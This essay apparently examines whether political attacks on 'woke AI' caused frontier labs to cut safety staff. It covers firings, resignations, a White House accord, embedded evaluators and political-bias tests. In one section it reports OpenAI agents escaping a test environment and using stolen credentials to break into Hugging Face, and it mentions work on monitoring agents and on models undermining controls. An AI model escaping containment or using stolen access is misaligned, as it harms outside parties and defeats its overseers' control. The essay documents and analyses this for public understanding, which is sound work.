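The harms that Lin described involve customers, revenue, reputation and public debate, but not lost safety jobs. If Anthropic had abandoned any safety research, its lawyers would have had reason to say so, because it would have strengthened their case. Their silence slightly favours the view that Anthropic made no such cuts. The evidence is weak because Lin blocked the restrictions before most of the expected losses could occur, and a company that sells itself on safety would be reluctant to announce that it was doing less safety work.

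Anthropic's conduct in the talks is more informative. It risked losing billions of dollars to keep two limits on military use, which it based partly on tests of what Claude could do reliably. In court it said giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Dismissing the people who do the testing would have been awkward after that. But commercial pressure had led it to give up most of its other restrictions on military use before anyone called it "woke" over the contract.

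Anthropic also did not make the kind of political appointment that Meta made when it put a Republican in charge of public policy just before Trump's return. Kahn reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had neither flattered Trump nor hired a "Trump whisperer". He adds that its employees and recruits see this as one of the company's attractions. Political attacks could therefore help Anthropic hire safety researchers rather than reduce its staff. But Kahn gives no hiring figures, and people who dislike the company's politics are less likely to apply in the first place.

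Anthropic did distance itself from effective altruism. Besides the denials by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Curi and Caputo report one by Amanda Askell, who said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Askell is a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Daniela Amodei made her remark in 2025, before Hegseth's post, so she wasn't responding to it, though she may have been responding to earlier critics. The company also had a nonpolitical reason to avoid the label, because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known supporters, had gone to prison for fraud. A company can easily drop the name without changing what its researchers do. The White House memo suggests that dropping it did not satisfy the critics.

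### What rivals could have learned

Lin thought the government meant to make a public example of Anthropic for other AI companies and defence contractors. Some contractors reacted quickly. Trade associations told her that companies had cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to rebuild products that used Claude. These were decisions about a supplier, and a company can replace Claude without changing its own safety staff.

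OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*). OpenAI had almost certainly been negotiating before Trump's post, so the agreement is poor evidence that it learned from Anthropic's punishment, although it may have known about Hegseth's ultimatum. It also had a commercial reason to take a competitor's place. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

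In June OpenAI held back the general release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Kahn says OpenAI has had a far easier time in Washington than Anthropic. Cooperating with the administration can therefore mean delaying a product as well as loosening company rules, and a company needs people who can assess the risks of either decision. Neither episode shows that OpenAI cut safety staff to please the government.

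The D.C. Circuit's ruling may give contractors more reason to worry than the February posts did. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

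Part of that uncertainty concerns safety work. At the July hearing, Harlow said that an executive's question about a military operation pointed to a "corporate moral judgment" that might end up in a later version of the model. Training a model to refuse some requests and asking how customers use it are both normal parts of frontier safety work. A cautious contractor could respond by keeping its safety researchers away from government projects or telling them not to question a customer. It could also hire more of them to document each model's restrictions, to give the Pentagon less reason to suspect hidden ones.

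## Departures and dismissals at frontier AI laboratories

Safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 often explained why in essays, letters and posts. They complained about product launches, advertising, secrecy and a shortage of computing time. In the best-known cases, nobody blamed politicians or activists who oppose safety work. xAI is the laboratory most closely connected to the backlash, because its owner, Elon Musk, is one of the people leading it.

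### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than humans, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left. The team disbanded, and OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

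Leike wrote that OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth" preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing time, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were willing to delay releases until new models met the company's safety bar. Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee under Altman (Morris 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee advises the board, so it could not replace a research team.

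OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder reported that Aschenbrenner had ties to effective altruism, but that it was not known whether they contributed to his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He had also sent the board a memo about the company's weak security. By his account, as reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist, and interviewers questioned him about his team's loyalty.

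If that account is accurate, the only political language in the case came from the side opposed to the backlash, since conservatives often accuse HR departments of calling reasonable concerns racist. The loyalty questions covered his actions in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. That fight is more likely than any outside campaign to have caused suspicion of effective altruists at OpenAI.

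Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left in 2024, came closest to giving a political reason. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human thinking. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. A company that lobbies for light regulation would have a reason to hold back alarming research by its employees even if no outsiders had attacked safety researchers.

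In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned and his AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, disbanded. By then about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage objected to increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish. He also thought fewer people would dismiss warnings about AI as hype if they came from outside the industry. But he had shown Altman a draft of his farewell post, and he mostly criticized AI companies in general. He also disagreed with Altman about China, warning that a "zero-sum mentality" makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

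All of these people left, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, while President Biden's administration was asking companies for more safety work. The number of later departures is therefore not enough to show that the backlash had an effect.

### Resignations and a firing in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in the second week of February 2026 with a letter that warned "the world is in peril". The letter was two pages long and had footnotes, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He gave no exact reason for leaving, but wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

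Anthropic was then negotiating with the Pentagon and had already given up most of its restrictions on military use. Sharma's remark about values could equally refer to those talks or to commercial compromises, but he mentioned neither. He resigned more than two weeks before Trump and Hegseth attacked the company in public posts, so those posts can't have been his reason.

The same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment, and nothing in the report suggests political pressure. The team focused more on promoting the company's mission than on testing its models, so its closure is weaker evidence of a reduction in safety staffing than the end of the Superalignment team.

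Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that week, gave a much clearer reason. She objected to the company's plans to advertise in ChatGPT, where users had confided their medical fears and relationship problems. She argued in a New York Times essay that an advertising business built on those conversations could manipulate people, and compared OpenAI's choices with Facebook's. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes her warning that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "to maximize engagement may already be underway".

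The Wall Street Journal reported another OpenAI case on 10 February. The company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The allegation does not necessarily reflect the campaign against DEI, since discrimination against men has long been illegal in the United States and the conflict before the firing was about a product.

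### xAI

Musk has accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and has promised that Grok, xAI's chatbot, will give unfiltered answers, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 two of xAI's co-founders left within about a day of each other, bringing departures to half of the original 12. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. He thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he had reorganised the company to work faster and had to part with some people.

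Former xAI employees gave a different explanation. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said that the company had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company and said xAI had let its safety team go. Musk has defended having no separate safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job and that Tesla and SpaceX do well without one.

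The former employees' claim that Musk saw safety measures as censorship is the only direct link in these cases between the ideas of the backlash and a loss of frontier safety staff. The claim has weaknesses as evidence, because the employees were anonymous and had left a company they disliked. But it is consistent with what Musk says in public and with what he did at Twitter, where he had also called moderation biased. It is also consistent with Grok's behaviour, which included generating sexual images of women and children without consent for weeks before xAI stopped it.

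xAI's rush to catch up with larger rivals could still explain some of the cuts, since an owner in a hurry might remove safety reviewers whatever his politics. Neither haste nor the owner's own politics required outside pressure, so xAI, like Twitter, is poor evidence that political attacks can make a reluctant company cut safety staff.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety problems. He says he had repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). These are allegations, but his lawsuit may produce better evidence, because his lawyers could ask a California court for the messages in which his managers discussed him.

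### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information to use in a task. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published their findings in late August.

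Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own inquiry. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

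The three gave separate accounts of what they had been told:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was the way he communicated with METR. Nobody put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.
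- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and, by her account, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

Balesni called the official grounds "pretextual", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied giving The Information its story about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, and let its researchers talk openly with outsiders.

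OpenAI replied the next day that the firings followed "a thorough investigation", CBS News reported. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as calling them a response to a "breach of trust" and "not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. This does not settle the dispute, because a company can support outside evaluation and still punish the employees who work most closely with evaluators.

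OpenAI's statements about METR differ slightly. It did not connect the firings with METR when it spoke to Fortune, but it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the complaint. The NPR statement is closer to Korbak's account. METR declined to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to give an auditor information must sometimes judge what is too sensitive to share, and could break a rule in good faith. To show that the rule was a pretext, the three would need to find colleagues who had shared similar material, or kept access to an inbox, without losing their jobs. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't make that comparison. Aschenbrenner's 2024 case is similar, because OpenAI accused him of leaking and he too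 had shared a document with outside researchers.

Neither side mentioned political attacks on safety work, and the politicians paying attention to OpenAI were asking for more safety work. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman about the rogue agents. He complained that the company had reportedly limited METR and Redwood to data from a single week. He also asked why OpenAI had released Astra when it knew the model was "less monitorable", linking to a post by Korbak to support that description.

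Political pressure like that letter could also affect staffing in a different way. When senators and regulators are looking for evidence against a company, its employees' public comments and conversations with auditors become more dangerous to it. Demands for more safety could therefore make executives less tolerant of safety staff who give outsiders information. No one involved has said that this happened, and the only evidence for it is that OpenAI dismissed Korbak about three weeks after the letter.

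The three said that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Wang thought the message to those who remained was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". This fear is plausible, particularly because OpenAI gave Korbak and Balesni so little detail that their colleagues can't tell which conversations to avoid. But nobody has measured how many people have stopped speaking. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for slower development in an open letter in July, so a similar letter now might show whether fewer are willing to sign.

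OpenAI has continued to work with METR, although the three feared in their letter that it would use their dismissal to end that work. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a critical report on how OpenAI watches its agents, and in November OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR. No independent finding on the firings had appeared by then. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covered the dispute again on 18 November without new evidence for either side.

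### Competition as the rival explanation

Most of the reasons that companies and former employees have given concern commerce, discipline or company priorities.

| Date | People | Company's explanation | Their explanation | Did anyone name outside political pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov (fired) | Leaks | Aschenbrenner: his warning about security | No |
| May 2024 | Leike (resigned) | Team's work redistributed | Too little investment in safety | No |
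| October 2024 | Brundage (resigned) | None reported | Limits on publishing, wish for independence | No |
| February 2026 | Sharma (resigned) | None reported | Difficulty of acting on values | No |
| February 2026 | Hitzig (resigned) | None reported | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Reported February 2026 | Beiermeister (fired) | Discrimination against a colleague | Denied the accusation | No |
| February 2026 | Ba (left xAI) | Reorganisation to work faster | None reported | No, though former staff cited Musk's own views |
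| Reported October 2026 | Korbak, Wang, Balesni (fired) | Mishandled information | Safety work and contact with outsiders | No |

Competition can reduce safety staffing even if no one decides to dismiss a researcher. The chips that a safety team uses for experiments could instead train the next model or serve paying customers. If OpenAI promises a safety team 20% of its computing time but delays delivering it, the team loses influence, and its members may resign because they can't do their research.

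Release dates create a similar conflict. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, although it had acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor. Blumenthal accused the company of putting performance and profit first. A safety team can seldom offer a benefit as easy to measure as an earlier launch. Ethics staff described the same problem to Ali and colleagues in 2022.

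Brundage and Kokotajlo both objected to restrictions on publishing. The shift from open research to products explains such complaints, which a shortage of staff or chips would not. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory that published much of its work. A company with customers and investors has more to keep secret, and research on its models' dangers can hurt sales. CNN reported that by February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave them another reason to control what employees said.

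However, competition has been intense since ChatGPT appeared, so any departure in the last four years will seem to fit this explanation. It also doesn't explain why the same companies hired safety researchers during those years. Outsiders don't have the figures for a better test, which would check whether OpenAI's safety teams lost people faster near major launches than at other times, and faster than other research teams whose work was equally far from sales.

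The people who give commercial reasons for leaving are also a selected group, because newspapers want stories about departures over product decisions, while a researcher who leaves for a better salary may say nothing. Still, there is more direct evidence for the commercial explanation than for the backlash. Leike and Hitzig described particular conflicts over resources and products, but nobody has described a meeting at OpenAI or Anthropic where an executive cut safety staff to satisfy political critics.

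### Political pressure for more safety work

By autumn 2026 the rogue agents had made safety a popular political demand. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A politician who attacked frontier safety work would therefore be opposing many voters on both the right and the left.

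The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas are harder to interpret than the polls because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic and could have been using the investigation to harass it. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had better relations with Washington, so harassment is less likely to be the whole explanation.

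Republican-led Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Such claims give a company a legal reason to employ people who can show a court what it tested.

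Congress had passed nothing by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to let the government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It had only one Republican backer, and Sacks had already attacked the idea of embedded safety evaluators in September, so the backlash may influence legislation more than staffing.

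The White House also asked for safety work, and on 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The document uses the term "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law.

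In December the companies agreed that by the 31st each would form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for technical controls are due a month later. The officials at the meeting included Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Michael Kratsios, who had criticised Biden's AI policies for promoting "equity". SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to the administration's request too, although former staff say the company had let its safety team go.

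The accord is the clearest official request for safety staff in this period, but a company could satisfy it with very little hiring. The company could rename an existing group, and the commitments set no minimum size for the group and no deadline for the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would offer "employee-like access" too. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

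Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

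Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages.

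OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Korbak called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, evidence that political pressure influenced at least how the company described its safety work.

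Outside evaluators can find problems that employees miss or are afraid to report, but they do not increase a company's own safety staff. OpenAI closed its preparedness team in August and let in outside evaluators in November. These evaluators work on short contracts and examine a limited set of questions, while an internal team can follow a model from design to release and argue for a delay. Hiring outside evaluators could make it easier to justify a smaller internal team.

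### Does this pressure offset the backlash?

Pressure for safety work probably affected frontier safety staffing more than the political backlash did. Regulators, voters and the White House all asked developers to prevent cyberattacks and loss of control, and large customers wanted the same. The backlash included Sacks's posts, the memo on effective altruism and the punishment of Anthropic, but none of these included a demand to dismiss safety researchers. Nobody has counted how many safety jobs either kind of pressure created or removed.

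Fairness teams gained much less. None of the accord's published deadlines concerns discrimination, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave companies no new reason to test how their products treat different social groups. Executives could satisfy both sets of politicians by expanding security work and neglecting fairness. The lawsuits about children give trust and safety teams some support, though only for part of their work.

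Political motives could also have influenced the departures without appearing in any public account. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, which gave them a financial reason to leave things out. Executives who cut safety staff to please the administration would also have reason to stay silent, because admitting it would anger employees and give the states' lawyers useful evidence.

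Leike, Hitzig and the three dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI openly and had no obvious reason to protect the politicians who attack AI safety. If managers had told them that political critics were behind a decision, at least one of them would probably have said so. Their silence on this point is therefore some evidence that managers told them no such thing. Their accounts are much less informative about conversations they never heard, such as those between a chief executive and a lobbyist. Kim's lawsuit and the state cases against OpenAI could bring some of those conversations into court.

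## Effects other than job cuts

Political pressure can change what safety staff test, how they describe their work and which outsiders they can learn from, even if nobody loses a job. Officials and companies have left more written evidence of such changes than of politically motivated job cuts.

### Two tests of political bias

In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of how evenly chatbots treat political views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning very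 biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's opinion, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its older models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, which gives conservative critics some support, although it is hard to write liberal and conservative questions that are equally charged.

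The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican views of health care. A model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

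| Model | Developer | Ran with a system prompt | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic uses a system prompt to tell Claude to be even-handed, and the company found that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with a prompt of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of them too, and the two models agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

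The two grader models disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader judges such answers.

### Did the executive orders prompt the tests?

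Neither company mentioned Trump's executive orders in its post. Anthropic says it has trained its models since early 2024 on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This training began about a year before Trump returned to office, but around the time of the dispute over Gemini's pictures. Anthropic has reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025, the month after Trump's first order on AI.

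The larger, automated test appeared four months after the July order and one month after David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Fortune (2025) described the post as a response to a political climate in which the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic clearly had the goal before the orders, but the orders may have influenced how much it spent on measuring progress and when it published the results.

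OpenAI's timing is harder to interpret, because work on its test could have begun shortly before or shortly after the second order. OpenAI called the test the result of a "months-long effort" and said the work built on an update from July 2025, the month of that order. In a post on intellectual freedom, it also said it had held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

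Both companies also had a commercial reason for the work. Harrison (2025) reports a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. When a prompt made the models take a more neutral position, more users trusted them. That trust would be useful to a company that wants customers from both parties, no matter who is president.

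The July 2025 order told vendors that they would have to meet a neutrality standard, so a published test could help them sell to the government. The government's detailed purchasing guidance came out in December 2025, after both tests, so it did not prompt either one. It suggested checking for bias with paired political prompts, which Anthropic was already using.

### Meta, Google and Apple

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed this on the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. Anthropic, using different requests, measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models it tested. Meta's announcement did not cite the January order, and it came before the July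 order and before Meta made Robby Starbuck an adviser on political bias. Meta executives had worried about conservative complaints since 2018, so the January order can't have started that concern.

Google's Gemini scored highest in Anthropic's test. Since a competitor ran the test, Google can't have designed it to favor its own product. But the test covered only text, so it doesn't show whether Google has fixed the kind of error that caused the dispute over Gemini's pictures. Google responded to that dispute in February 2024, long before either order, by promising better testing.

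Politico compared the 2024 and March 2025 versions of the guidelines that the contractor Transperfect gave workers in Barcelona who evaluate answers from Apple's AI. The 2025 version dropped the sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", according to Particle News. It also mentioned Trump more often and added vaccines and elections to the list of sensitive topics. Apple denies making any political change.

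Other changes don't fit a plan to please Trump. Under the new version, workers had to look more carefully at requests that stereotype groups of people. It added Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to the sensitive topics, which a company selling phones worldwide would have reason to do. It also classified questions about Apple and its executives as sensitive, which suggests Apple was trying to protect its brand in general.

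Apple told Politico that its approach had not changed, and Transperfect said it had made more than 70 routine updates in the past year. AppleInsider pointed out that both companies denied a change in "policy", the word Politico used, but did not deny that the guidelines had changed. The dispute is about the reason for the edits. The full series of dated versions would show whether the section on racism disappeared just after the election or in an unrelated revision. A comparison of two versions can't show this, because many smaller updates came between them.

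### Improvement or displacement?

More attention to political bias can improve safety work. People ask chatbots about abortion, immigration and elections, and a chatbot that argues better for one side could influence many of them without their noticing. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions from its test for political bias so that other developers could repeat it. Critics can therefore check Anthropic's claims, which they could not do with Google's hidden instruction to vary the people in Gemini's pictures.

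The study of users supports this view because Democrats, who had less reason than Republicans to complain about a left-leaning chatbot, perceived the same slant. However, people's impressions don't measure bias directly. A user may think an answer is slanted because it states a fact that embarrasses one party. Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures might give quite different results.

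Some argue that work on political even-handedness takes time and money from work on discrimination. A chatbot could pass even-handedness tests by writing equally good essays for both parties, and still rate the same CV lower when it carries a name common among Black Americans. If the government rewards vendors for political neutrality and treats fairness between social groups as ideology, managers have a reason to move staff from discrimination work to political neutrality work.

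Tests for political bias and tests for discrimination use similar methods, since a tester can change the politics of a request or the name on a CV and then compare the answers. The same staff could do both if they had enough time. OpenAI and Anthropic kept running discrimination tests when they expanded their political ones. Their technical reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 include results from BBQ, a standard test of social stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes two people of different ages or races and asks which one did something bad, without giving enough information to tell, so the model should reply that it can't know.

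These reports make it unlikely that fairness work was completely displaced at the two companies, but they don't rule out partial displacement, because running an existing test takes much less work than looking for new kinds of discrimination. Some displacement at other companies could explain the drop in fairness work in the McKinsey survey, but so could new technology. The evidence that fairness was displaced is much clearer for government agencies.

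### What the government removed from its AI work

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops voluntary standards for American industry. In early 2025 it removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute, and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. The earlier version had asked researchers to help find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth, Wired reported in March. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's directive on ideological bias was reaching government scientists and their outside partners.

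In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce risks. This instruction is direct evidence that political leaders wanted technical staff to stop treating these subjects as AI risks. Brookings compared the administration's approach with the top-down censorship that Trump said he opposed.

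The Commerce Department had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had long served as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". Yet he had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing in January, according to Fortune (2025).

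Under its new name, the centre kept much of the work that frontier safety teams do. Its duties include testing models for risks related to cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. The description of its work no longer includes fairness, and the department's statement does not mention discrimination either.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune reported that Britain said the institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-generated disinformation. The announcement came days after Vice President Vance argued for less regulation at the Paris summit. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but it could also have decided on its own that security mattered more.

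In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations that had supported the original institute. It became the NIST AI Consortium, with more emphasis on innovation and the use of American technology. NIST cited Trump's January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan as reasons for the group's new work, so this is one of the few changes that an official document links to an executive order. The consortium had grown to more than 280 organisations, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

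Some of the old subjects remained. One of the consortium's six task groups has "bias effects" in its name and studies misinformation, among other problems, for intelligence agencies. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements, so it is hard to say how much its practical work changed.

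By November 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change is not evidence of a further retreat from safety, because it follows Trump's preferred term for all AI.

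### Changes at the head of the centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. It then replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run a science office in the first Trump administration (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

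This is the closest known case to a politically motivated dismissal from an AI safety post, but the motive is inferred from the timing. The department must have known that Burns had worked at Anthropic when it chose him. If that was the problem, someone probably objected later, and emails from those few days could show who. The department could also have preferred Fall for his experience in government.

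Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That would not explain why the department chose a temporary replacement for Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the centre.

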